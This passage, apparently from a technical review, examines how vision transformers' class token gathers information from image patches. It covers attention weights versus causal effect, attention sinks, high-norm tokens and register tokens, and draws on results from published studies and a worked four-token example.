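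The formula also allows a patch to contribute a large share of the output yet have little effect when removed. Suppose two patches show the same piece of fur, their transformed vectors are identical, and each has weight 0.5. Each contributes half of the output. If either is deleted, the other's weight rises to 1 and the output stays the same. Images contain many near-duplicate patches, such as neighbouring patches of sky or grass, so this should be common.

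Each token's term in the sum measures only what that token added to the output. It leaves out the weight that the token drew away from others, because that effect is already part of the others' terms. If we keep the weights frozen and set only A's value vector to zero, share and effect match again, because the output changes by exactly A's term, to (0.50, 0.40). Cunningham and Cirone's removal test works this way within each layer, so it mostly measures whether a ranking finds large and well-aligned terms, and it captures little of the competition for weight. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a method for language models, instead removes both the scores and the values of a passage and rescales the remaining weights.

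Removing a token sometimes changes the output more with rescaling and sometimes more without it. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares the two methods for whole sets of tokens. When the deleted tokens have nearly the same average value as the remaining ones, the rescaled output stays close to the original, even if the deleted tokens held much of the weight. When the averages differ, rescaling can make the error worse. In the example, deleting A moves the output by 0.085 without rescaling and by 0.88 with it.

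Fesser and colleagues observed something like patch A in trained vision transformers. For heavily attended tokens with short value vectors, setting the value to zero or replacing it with that of a similar token from another image changed the final patch tokens little. Removing the attention to them was considerably more disruptive. Fesser and colleagues conclude that such a token lets the head write almost nothing.

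The outcome also depends on the weights that the remaining tokens already had, since rescaling divides the freed weight among them in proportion to those weights. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in several vision-language models, removing a heavily attended image token shifts its weight to a heavily attended text token. The object in question gains little weight, and the models' answers stay nearly the same.

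### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first argued about the gap between attention weight and effect in text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether different weights would have changed the prediction. Most of their models were recurrent networks, an older design, with a single attention layer.

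For the first question, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and with the change in the prediction when they left a word out. For the second, they randomly shuffled the weights, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but still gave practically the same prediction. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the weights did not correlate consistently with either measure, and many alternative weights produced similar outputs. Jain and Wallace argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, it is hard to present the original ones as the reason for it.

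Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the second test gives the search too much freedom because it computes a separate set of alternative weights for every input, whereas a trained model has to produce all its weights with one set of parameters. They also questioned the test's assumption that an explanation must be the only possible one. They suggested judging a set of weights with a simple diagnostic network, in addition to searching for alternatives.

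The objection about freedom is sound, because finding that some numbers would have given the same answer does not show that the model could have produced them.

The poor agreement with gradients was found for weights alone, and weighted value terms might agree better. The poor agreement with the effect of leaving a word out is partly a problem for these terms too, because they also omit competition. Patch A, for example, has a share of 0 but an effect of 0.15. The alternative weights are a direct problem for the terms, since different weights on the same value vectors give different terms with nearly the same sum.

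### Many sets of weights, one output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2020) explained mathematically why alternative weights exist in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. A set of attention weights is identifiable if no other set gives the same output from the same value vectors. In the four-token example, weights of 0.657 for the class token, 0 for patch A, 0.226 for B and 0.117 for C also produce (0.56, 0.46), so the output can stay the same even when A has no weight.

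In ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, a head combines 197 value vectors with 64 entries each. Keeping the head's output fixed imposes at most 64 conditions on the weights, and keeping their sum at 1 imposes one more. This leaves at least 132 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. With 32-pixel patches there are only 50 tokens, and if their value vectors are linearly independent, only one set of weights gives that output. Whether the weights are unique therefore seems a poor test of whether attention explains predictions, since the result can depend on patch size.

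*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition, similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, that the head must be able to compute the alternative weights. Since a query with 64 entries cannot set 197 scores independently, the head may be unable to change its weights in many of the 132 directions.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, and call the rest effective attention. In the example, this reduces A's weight from 0.6 to 0.013 and changes B's to 0.225 and C's to 0.117. The class token's weight drops to 0 because its transformed vector is zero. Effective attention can be negative and need not add up to 1, which *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) considers a defect and tries to fix with a different projection. Kobayashi and colleagues object that the method depends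 on the length of the input, because for short texts it returns the original weights, however small some of the transformed vectors are.

Non-identifiability limits what one can infer from a head's output, but anyone who runs the network can read the weights directly. The weighted value terms are therefore definite for a given run, even though another set of terms could have had the same sum. The alternative weights above would change B's contribution to the margin for dog over cat from +0.4 to +0.45 and C's from −0.3 to −0.35, leaving the total at 0.1.

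## Why the class token collects information from the patches

Two reasons explain why the class token in a trained network collects the information needed for a prediction. First, it can get information about the image only from the patches, through attention. Second, the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, usually depends on the patches only through the class token.

### Image content can enter only through attention

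If we remove the patches from the class token's attention in every layer, each head applies softmax only to the class token's own score, and the final class token is the same for every image.

The proof is by induction on the layers. At the input, $z_0^0$ is the same for every image. Assume that $z_0^{l-1}$ is too. Layer normalisation uses only the token's own entries, so $x_0 = \mathrm{LN}(z_0^{l-1})$ doesn't depend on the image either. Softmax over a single score gives a weight of 1, so each head adds $W_{OV}x_0 + W_O b_V$, which is also the same for every image. The MLP's only input is the updated class token, so the vector it adds doesn't depend on the image. Therefore $z_0^l$ is the same for every image, and this holds for every layer up to $L$.

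Any difference between the class tokens of two images must therefore start with what the patches contribute to some attention head's sum of value vectors. For this reason, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, treat it as trivial that the class token needs attention.

The proof removes the patches before softmax, and this matters. If the head computed its weights over all tokens and we then deleted the patches' terms, the class token's own term would remain, multiplied by a weight that depends on the patches' scores. A head that gave the class token a weight of 0.1 for one image and 0.5 for another would still write different vectors for the two. For two images with weights $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_i'$ and OV-transformed tokens $u_i$ and $u_i'$, the outputs of a head differ by

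$$o - o' = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i\,(u_i - u_i') \;+\; \sum_{i=0}^{N} (\alpha_i - \alpha_i')\,u_i'$$

The first sum comes from differences in the vectors the tokens would write, and the second from differences in how the head distributes its attention weight. A token that would write the same vector for every image can therefore still pass on information through the weight it gets.

How much information has to flow is a separate question. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* varies a training penalty on what attention writes, producing networks that range from processing each patch independently to using unrestricted attention.

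The proof also doesn't specify the route, so content from a patch may pass through several other tokens before it reaches the class token. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) tests the common belief that the class token selects its features from the most relevant patches of the last layer. The test used four sizes of DINOv2 with register tokens, which are extra tokens without a patch of their own. In the two smaller models, the last layer's patches alone produced almost the same image representation as all the tokens together. In the largest, the registers alone came closer to that full representation than the patches alone did. Like the class token, registers start out the same for every image, so by the same proof any information they hold about an image came from its patches in earlier layers.

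### What the loss asks of the patches

Training adjusts a network by computing gradients, which measure how the loss $\ell$ would respond to a small change in each number. In an ordinary classifier, $\ell$ depends on the final class token and not on the final patch tokens, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i^L} = 0 \qquad \text{for } i \geq 1$$

Patches receive gradient only along paths that end at the class token. In the last block, the only such path runs through the class token's own attention. For one head without a value bias, let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. The gradient that reaches a normalised patch token through this head is then

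$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} = \alpha_i\, W_{OV}^{\top}\delta \;+\; \alpha_i\,\langle \delta,\, u_i - o\rangle\,\frac{W_K^{\top} q}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

In each head, the gradient that reaches a patch from the class token has two terms, one through the patch's value vector and one through its key. Both are proportional to the class token's attention weight on that patch, so a patch with near-zero weight in every head of the last layer gets almost no gradient there. In earlier blocks, a patch can also affect the loss by changing other patches that the class token attends to later.

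The second term describes how training adjusts the class token's attention weights. In the four-token example, raising a token's score changes the margin for dog over cat at the rate $\alpha_i\langle w, u_i - o\rangle$. This rate is +0.38 for patch B, −0.31 for patch C, −0.06 for patch A and −0.01 for the class token. If the picture shows a dog, training therefore raises B's score and lowers C's. It also lowers A's score slightly, even though A is not evidence for either animal, because weight on A leaves less for B.

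Since the final patch tokens go unused, the last block's MLP learns only from its effect on the class token. Vilas and colleagues may have found a result of this when they measured, across all tokens, how often the class that an MLP's output favoured was also the class that the residual stream favoured afterwards. In their 12-block models with a class token, the two agreed most often in block 11. In a model that averages its final patch tokens instead, they agreed most often in the last block. The researchers suggest that this is because the last MLP's changes to the patch tokens can affect the answer only in that model.

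When the patches have their own loss, the gradient at the final patch tokens is no longer zero, so the last block has to produce useful patch tokens as well as a useful class token. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, note that most methods, including CLIP, apply a loss only to the class token, but that DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 train the class token and patches with separate losses. This approach goes back to iBOT, which combined a loss on the class token with masked image modelling, the task of filling in hidden patches.

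Without a patch loss, training doesn't directly preserve the information each patch token holds about its own square of the image. Marouani and colleagues trained networks with DeiT-III, which uses class labels and no patch loss, and measured at intervals how well the patch tokens could be used to outline objects. Performance peaked around the middle of training and then dropped considerably. They attribute the drop to the missing patch loss, which is plausible but untested, since they didn't add one to the same method.

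### Class information by depth

To see when the class appears in each token, Vilas and colleagues multiplied the tokens after every block by the network's class vectors, the $w_k$ that it normally applies only to the final class token. They then noted where the correct class ranked. Their score, class identifiability, is

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class, counted from 0}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

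so that 1 means first place. They used seven vision transformers and five images per class from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet in which the objects have outlines.

The average score rose with depth for both the class token and the patch tokens. In the last block, the correct class ranked first for 67 per cent of patch tokens in ViT-B/16 and 61 per cent in ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches. Patches on the object reached high scores in earlier blocks than patches on the background, but both scored high in deep blocks.

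Oddly, the patches can be read this way even though training never applied the class vectors to them. This is probably because the matrices that prepare the class token for those vectors also act on the patches and leave them in a similar state. But the loss doesn't require the patches to be readable. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) examines whether the class must be decodable from a vision transformer's patches. It constructs a network with a free parameter that can take any nonzero value without changing the class token's scores, so those scores don't fully determine the network's internal states.

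In every model, the share of images in which at least one patch token ranked the correct class first was higher than the model's accuracy. Some misclassified images therefore contain a patch that would have given the right answer by itself. This test is lenient because only one patch per image has to succeed, out of 49 in ViT-B/32, and the network has no label to identify which patch is correct.

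Vilas and colleagues also scored each patch by how much increasing attention to it would strengthen a chosen class in the class token. They could remove up to 60 per cent of the lowest-scoring patches from ViT-B/32 without reducing accuracy, and sometimes accuracy improved. If the chosen class is the correct one, the label has helped to select the patches, so the improvement is less surprising.

Information also flows from the class token back to the patches, because patches attend to the class token too. Information that the class token gathers in layer 5 can enter a patch in layer 6 and return to the class token in layer 7. Li and colleagues divide a head's attention matrix into regions by which kind of token attends to which. With 197 tokens, the class token has one weight for itself and 196 for the patches, while the patches have 196 weights for the class token and 38,416 for themselves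 and each other.

Information passing from the class token back to the patches seems to matter little for recognising the class. When Vilas and colleagues set the attention between patches and class token to zero in ViT-B/32, the proportion of final patch tokens that ranked the correct class first didn't change. When they instead set the attention between different patches to zero, it fell from 60.73 to 0.12 per cent, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Part of this drop may come from the method, because removing so much attention leaves the patches in states that didn't occur when the later layers were trained. Removing patches from the input had a milder effect. Without the background, the proportion for object patches fell from 72 to 45 per cent. Without the object, the proportion for background patches fell from 56 to 39 per cent, so the background evidently carries some class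 information of its own.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tested how late the class token can start collecting information from the patches. In layers 1 to 11 of a ViT-B/16, they let the patches attend only to each other. They ran the class token through the same layers without patches, which gives the same vector for every image, as in the proof above. They then combined the two in layer 12, so all the image information in the class token came from that layer's attention. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.20 to 78.61 per cent, without retraining.

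Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the class token collects global information mostly in the last layer, which acts as learned pooling over the whole image. As evidence, they applied the classifier to each final patch token separately, and it classified 75.75 per cent of images correctly on average. The 5.6-point loss in the first experiment still leaves some role for earlier layers, but it combines two effects, because the class token couldn't collect information before layer 12 and the patches couldn't read from the class token. Vilas and colleagues' result suggests that the second effect is small, though they used a different model and measure.

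CLIP has a similar pattern. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) fitted a linear classifier to the tokens at each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14. Classification from the class token was worse than from the average ordinary patch in the middle layers, and became better only in the final layers. The class token may not collect information this late in every network. Lappe and Giese find that in large DINOv2 models without registers, the class token serves as a kind of register. The residual connection carries what the class token already holds past the last attention layer, so its final representation need not match what that layer takes from the patches.

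### Other ways to combine the patches

A class token is one of several ways to combine many patches into one vector. All compute a weighted sum, but they differ in where the weights come from and which tokens the weights apply to.

| Method | Weights | Tokens in the sum | Can the patches read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Attention in every layer; the query depends on the image from layer 2 on | Patches at every depth, and the class token | Yes, in the next layer |
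| Average pooling | $1/N$ for every patch | Final patches | No |
| Attention pooling | Attention with one learned query | Final patches | No |
| Class-attention (CaiT) | Attention in about two added layers | Final patches, and the class token | No |

Average pooling gives each of 196 patches a weight of 1/196, whatever it shows. Averaging the vectors of patches A, B and C from the example gives (0.70, 1.03), which favours cat by 0.33, while the attention weights favoured dog by 0.1. A network trained with average pooling would adapt. Its attention layers can still move content between patches before pooling, and a patch with a longer vector has more influence on the average. Every final patch token also gets the same gradient, so the last block's changes to the patches are no longer wasted. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) lists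 two further advantages. Pooling avoids the computation needed for the class token's attention, and an average doesn't depend on where content is in the image, whereas a class token has to learn to ignore position.

A vision transformer doesn't need a class token, because it can classify images from the average of the patches instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got very poor results from this average pooling at first, but the gap was fully explained by the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. A model can also use both methods, and *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) classifies images from the class token and the average patch side by side.

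Attention pooling lies between the two designs. After the last block, a learned query that is the same for every image attends to the final patch tokens. The attention weights vary between images only because the keys do, as with the class token in the first layer. According to *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, the image encoder SigLIP 2 has no class token and uses a multi-head version of this pooling.

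In *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021), Touvron, Cord and colleagues argue that the ordinary design uses the same weights for two conflicting purposes, guiding attention between patches and summarising the image for the classifier. Their model, CaiT, first passes the patches through the usual layers without the class token. The class token then joins them for a few class-attention layers, which update only the class token, so no information flows from it back to the patches. The heads in these layers work as usual but process one query instead of 197, so the computation for attention grows in proportion to the number of patches rather than its square. An MLP follows each class-attention layer, and adding more than two such pairs brought no further gain.

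Touvron and colleagues compared the designs on DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone:

| Design | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Class token from the start, 12 layers | 79.9 |
| Average pooling, 12 layers | 80.3 |
| Class token added after layer 2, 4 or 8 | 80.0 |
| Class token added after layer 10 | 80.5 |
| Class token added after layer 11 | 80.3 |
| 10 ordinary layers and 2 class-attention layers | 80.3 |
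| 11 ordinary layers and 1 class-attention layer | 80.6 |
| 12 ordinary layers and 1 or 2 class-attention layers | 80.8 |

A network trained with a late class token loses no accuracy, which fits Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that the early layers contribute little to the class token. With 10 ordinary and 2 class-attention layers, the network matches the accuracy of average pooling and beats the original design by 0.4 points, using 4.0 billion operations per image instead of 4.6 billion. The most accurate network has one extra layer and about 2 million more parameters, so part of its gain may come from the added size. The differences are small, and the comparison includes no error ranges.

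In CaiT, the class token receives all its image information in two layers, from patch tokens that no longer change. This simplifies attribution by keeping the list of weighted value terms short. In the attention maps of a small CaiT model, Touvron and colleagues saw that the first of these layers focused on the object and the second more on its surroundings. But the patch tokens have already exchanged information in the ordinary layers before these two, so the shorter list doesn't make it easier to tell which image patch the content first came from.

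### Separate weights for the two kinds of token

Marouani and colleagues make much the same complaint as Touvron and colleagues (the two papers share an author, Hervé Jégou), but they keep the class token in every layer. They first measured the cosine similarity between the class token and the patches, averaged over 1,000 images and all blocks of a DINOv2 ViT-L. Attention makes the class token and the patches more similar. The normalisation before the next attention layer separates them again, and their similarity becomes negative in DINOv2 without registers and in DeiT-III. The similarity among patches stays positive and changes little. This separation between the class token and the patches is strongest in the early blocks and near the end of the network.

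Normalisation that applies the same gain and bias to every token can separate two kinds of token if some entries of the vector are large for only one kind. Suppose the class token is (6, 2, 0) and a patch is (6, 0, 2). Their cosine is 0.9 because the first entry dominates both. Ignoring the subtraction of the mean, a gain of (0.1, 1, 1) turns them into (0.6, 2, 0) and (0.6, 0, 2), which have a cosine of 0.08. Marouani and colleagues found entries in a DINOv2 network that were large for patches and almost zero for the class token, and the two kinds of token shared fewer of their largest entries in deeper layers. This separation is useful because a head applies the same query and key matrices to every token, so it can treat the class token differently from a patch only if their normalised vectors differ.

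Marouani and colleagues then gave the class and patch tokens separate weights in some layers, while still letting them attend to each other. Their main model was a ViT-L trained with DINOv2 for 600,000 steps on ImageNet-22K, a larger version of ImageNet. Each attention head also included learned biases to suppress patch tokens with unusually long vectors. To test the model, they froze it and trained linear layers on its tokens for three kinds of task. Segmentation assigns each part of an image to a category and is scored by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones.

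| Layers with separate weights | Extra parameters | Classification (%) | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalisation, all blocks | 0.05% | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Normalisation, and query, key and value matrices in the first third | 8% | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |
| Normalisation, and MLPs in the first third | 22% | 85.1 | 65.2 | 1.189 |
| Query, key and value matrices in the first third only | about 8% | 85.4 | 64.7 | 1.211 |

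"Normalisation" here includes LayerScale, a learned scaling of each layer's output that Touvron and colleagues introduced with CaiT. Separate weights do not increase the number of operations per image, because each token still passes through one set. The gain depends mostly on normalisation, since separate query, key and value matrices improve results little without it. The gain also depends on depth. Separating every layer in the first half of the blocks raised the segmentation score to 65.7, while separating those in the second half gave 64.5, no better than the original. Marouani and colleagues suggest that early separation matters because the class token begins as a learned constant, very unlike a patch.

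The improvement is in the patches; classification changed by at most 0.2 per cent across the variants of DINOv2 and DeiT-III tested with the final design. If sharing weights creates a conflict in these networks, it seems to harm the patches' local information more than the class token's summary. The benefit was smaller in ViT-B and ViT-H than in ViT-L, with slight losses on a few tasks, and a ViT-L trained with DeiT-III did not improve.

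CaiT did worse than the ordinary design when both were trained by the DINOv2 method. It reached 84.0 per cent in classification against 85.3, and 85.2 against 85.4 when both had the learned attention biases. The advantage that Touvron and colleagues measured on a small network with labelled images therefore did not carry over. But Marouani and colleagues trained CaiT with the settings they used for DINOv2, and the learning rate may not have suited it. Average pooling looked poor at first for that reason.

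## Attention to tokens that carry little local content

In many large vision transformers, some of the brightest spots in an attention map lie on blank sky or a plain wall instead of the object. One cause is softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no patch contains useful information.

### Where unneeded weight goes

If a head helps only with furry animals, its best output for a picture of a bridge is zero. The weighted value terms could cancel, but the weights would have to balance exactly for every such image. A simpler solution is to put most of the weight on one token whose OV-transformed vector is close to zero, such as patch A in the four-token example. Researchers call such a token an attention sink if many tokens attend to it.

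Fesser and colleagues prove that such a token must have a short vector if the output is to stay small. Suppose token $s$ receives a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, no transformed vector is longer than $V$, and the output is no longer than $\delta$. Then

$$\lVert u_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

This holds because the token's own term equals the output minus the other terms, whose combined length is at most $\epsilon V$. With a weight of 0.95, $V = 3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the token's value vector has length at most 0.26.

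Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head on random vectors. The head had to output zero for some vectors and copy the rest, so it could not succeed by always outputting zero. In the runs they tested, one token's value vector shrank towards zero, and the vectors that needed a zero output attended to that token. Their results from vision transformers with a gate, which lets a head scale down its output directly, are consistent with this, as they no longer detected sinks with short value vectors in these networks.

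A sink can also have a value vector of ordinary length. If the vector and its weight hardly change between images, the head adds nearly the same vector each time, much like a bias. In trained vision transformers, replacing such a sink's value with another sink's value disturbed the final patch tokens much less than replacing it with an ordinary patch's value. Much of what these sinks add therefore seems to be common to all sinks.

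In language models, sinks usually sit at the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, attributes this to the rule that each word can attend only to earlier ones. Vision transformers have no such rule, and their sinks often fall on uniform background. The class token can also be a sink, and it can switch a head off by attending to itself. Fesser and colleagues found that it was the main sink in the early layers of two DINOv2 models and one CLIP model, and that patches were the main sinks in deeper layers.

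### High-norm tokens and trained registers

A sink is a token that receives a lot of attention, and a high-norm token is one whose vector is long. The same tokens are often both, and research on vision transformers began with high-norm tokens.

In DINOv2-g, which has 40 layers, most patch tokens have output vectors with a length below 100, but 2.37 per cent have a length above 150. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that these longer tokens separate from the others around layer 15 and appear only after a third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them. They occur on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as patches of sky.

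To find out what high-norm tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to single tokens. The classifier identified a patch's place in the grid for 41.7 per cent of ordinary tokens but only 22.8 per cent of high-norm ones. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. For the class of the whole image, the order was reversed:

| Token given to the classifier | ImageNet (%) | Aircraft types (%) | Car models (%) |
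|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 |
| High-norm patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 |

A classifier can identify a car from a single background patch's token almost as well as from the class token. Darcet and colleagues propose that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information.

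The classifiers show that the information is there, but not that the class token retrieves it. Retrieval also depends on the heads' value matrices. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, Darcet and colleagues saw the high-norm patches clearly in maps of the keys and queries but not in maps of the values. They suggest that the value matrix maps these tokens to nearly zero, in which case a head would take almost nothing from them, whatever they store.

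As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues trained networks with register tokens, which the networks discard at the output. High norms then appeared in the registers instead of the patches. On the aircraft images, a classifier reached 71.1 per cent accuracy from a register, close to the 73.3 per cent reached from a high-norm patch in a network without registers.

DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent. LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features, improved more with DINOv2, locating the object in 55.4 per cent of images instead of 35.3. With OpenCLIP, where LOST used the value vectors, the figure fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. This fits the observation that the values had hardly been affected.

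### Moving high norms to an untrained token

Adding registers requires retraining the network. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* by finding where the high norms come from. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they measured the length of the longest patch vector after each attention layer and MLP, averaged over 1,000 images. This length jumped at the layer 6 MLP, and the class token's largest attention weight rose right afterwards. Fewer than ten of that MLP's neurons (the entries of its hidden layer) were consistently very active on high-norm patches. DINOv2-L showed the same pattern at layer 17, with fewer than 25 neurons.

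To test whether such neurons cause the high norms, Jiang and colleagues selected ten of them from the layers before the jump. They copied each neuron's highest activation to one chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. That patch then became the high-norm token, and the class token attended to it. Random neurons did not have this effect, even with equally high activations.

A patch that becomes a high-norm token also stops passing on what it shows. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph with the name of a different object written on it. Such attacks succeeded for 50.5 per cent of test images. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms to the patches with the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5 per cent, about the same as when they painted over the writing (7.6 per cent).

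The high-norm activations can also be moved outside the image. Jiang and colleagues did this without any training by adding a token that started as all zeros and moving the activations there. OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3 per cent. With DINOv2-L, LOST's success rate rose from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 56.2 per cent for a version trained with registers.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps show whether the stored information matters. Setting the neurons to zero, without moving their activations elsewhere, reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent. They then gave every head one extra key and one extra value, fixed at the added token's averages over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3 per cent, although these vectors are the same for every image.

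For this network and task, a constant can therefore replace the high-norm token, so the image information in that token is not needed. The weight on the constant can still vary between images, which is all that switching a head off requires. This may not hold for every network. Lappe and Giese's result suggests that the class token in the largest DINOv2 model may take more than a constant from the registers.

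### Which networks have high-norm tokens

Darcet and colleagues treated bright spots in attention maps and high-norm tokens as the same thing. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* that the two coincide in DINOv2-G but not in general. In DINOv2-L, some patches receive a lot of attention from the class token without having an unusually high norm.

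Baxevanakis and colleagues also looked for high norms in other networks and found them in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, but not in DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) or in the two smallest DINOv2 models they tested. Model size alone therefore doesn't explain the high norms. Earlier results had already suggested this, since Darcet and colleagues found high norms in the base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III.

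The classification test was repeated on ImageNet, using the longest 2 per cent of patch tokens in each network. The last two networks in the table are hierarchical, meaning they merge patches between stages. They have no class token, so the first column gives their result for the average patch.

| Network | Class token or average (%) | Ordinary patch (%) | Longest 2 per cent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
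| DINOv2-G | 81.6 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.8 | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT-III-M | 81.1 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 74.8 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 82.0 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 80.9 | 69.3 | 63.5 |

The longest 2 per cent of a network's tokens do not always stand out from the rest. In DINOv2-S they don't, and they hold hardly more class information than other patches. In PVT-b2 the distribution of lengths has two distinct peaks, yet the long tokens hold less class information than the others. The link between length and global information thus seems to depend on the architecture.

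Only DINOv2 was available both with and without trained registers, so the study's results don't settle the question in its title for the other networks. In DINOv2, registers raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points at each of the four sizes, including the two without high-norm patches. Part of the gain must therefore come from something other than removing such patches, perhaps ordinary variation between training runs.

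The findings on DINOv2-S also weaken a recent claim that high-norm tokens carry texture and background instead of global information. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) base this claim in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* on layer 8 of this small model, where they selected the 2.37 per cent of patches with the highest norms. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a vector as a sum of a few recurring features. Removing the five most active features from the high-norm patches reduced the similarity to the original representations by only 0.31 per cent, compared with 48.17 per cent for the registers in the version of the model trained with registers.

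If the model has no real high-norm tokens, the first figure describes ordinary patches with somewhat higher norms than the rest. The second figure is weak evidence about particular features, because removing the five least active features was nearly as disruptive (47.05 per cent).

### Masking sinks at different depths

The importance of sinks changes with depth. In CLIP ViT-L/14, *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports two or three high-norm tokens per image, which form in the middle layers and then draw attention from all the other tokens. The study replaced them with nearby ordinary tokens at different layers and measured how well the model matched images with captions. Replacing them before they formed made no difference, because other patches became sinks instead. Replacing them just after they formed reduced performance slightly, and performance dropped considerably only when the study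 also replaced the patches that would otherwise have become sinks.

Removing sinks in the final layers had the opposite effect. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.96 to 76.26 per cent. When retrieving images from captions, the model ranked the right image first in 37.47 per cent of cases, up from 35.33. These are also the layers in which the class token overtakes ordinary patches in class information. According to the study, the results improved because sinks in these layers take weight away from patches with useful content. The gain in retrieval is the better evidence, since the gain in accuracy is very small and DINOv2's accuracy did not change.

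### Lazy aggregation

Information about the object can also reach background tokens that do not have high norms. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between each final patch token and the final class token, and counted how often the most similar patch lay inside the labelled box around the object. For ResNets, which have no class token, it used the average of the final features instead.

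| Network | Most similar patch lies in the box (%) |
|---|---|
| ViT | 42.7 |
| ViT with registers | 41.5 |
| ResNet | 68.4 |
| ViT trained with DINO | 45.3 |
| ResNet trained with DINO | 71.1 |

Registers remove the high norms without improving the score, and the DINO model scores almost as low even though it has no high-norm tokens. High norms therefore can't be the main cause of the low scores. How low 42.7 per cent is depends on the size of the boxes, because the chance that a randomly picked patch falls inside a box equals the average share of the image that a box covers.

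Shi and colleagues also covered parts of the images given to a ViT-B/16. Covering the patches most similar to the class token, up to 70 per cent of the image, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Covering the least similar patches reduced accuracy sharply.

Shi and colleagues attribute both results to what they call lazy aggregation. An image label doesn't specify where the object is, and attention lets every patch read from every other. They argue that training therefore settles on the easiest solution, in which information about the object spreads into the many background tokens and the class token represents the image through them.

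There is good evidence that information spreads between tokens. The pixels of the patches whose tokens are most similar to the class token hardly affect accuracy, so what those tokens share with the class token probably comes largely from elsewhere in the image. Vilas and colleagues' experiment supports this more directly, since the class could be identified from background patches less often once the object was removed.

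Shi and colleagues also limited attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small. This raised the score from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, as expected if attention spreads the information, but accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. Larger patches raised the score from 44 to 52 per cent, but this result is harder to interpret because larger patches also reduce the proportion of background tokens, so a random choice may score higher too.

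The evidence that the class token collects information from the background is much weaker. Shi and colleagues write that it attends mostly to background patches, but their evidence is cosine similarity, which measures neither attention weights nor weighted value terms. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it doesn't show whether information passed from a patch to the class token, from the class token to the patch, or from another token to both.

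The four-token example shows that a patch's similarity to the class token can be a misleading guide to how much the patch contributed. Suppose the OV matrix leaves tokens unchanged and the final class token is the head's output, (0.56, 0.46). The cosine similarity with the class token is then 0.995 for patch A, 0.93 for patch B and 0.22 for patch C. Patch A is the most similar, although its contribution weight is only 0.12, compared with 0.81 for patch B.

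Covering parts of the image also doesn't show whether the class token gets information about the object directly from the object's patches or through background tokens. A covered patch still has a token, which can pick up information about the object from other patches and pass it on, so the model could stay accurate in either case. Separating the two routes would require blocking the class token's attention to background tokens while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

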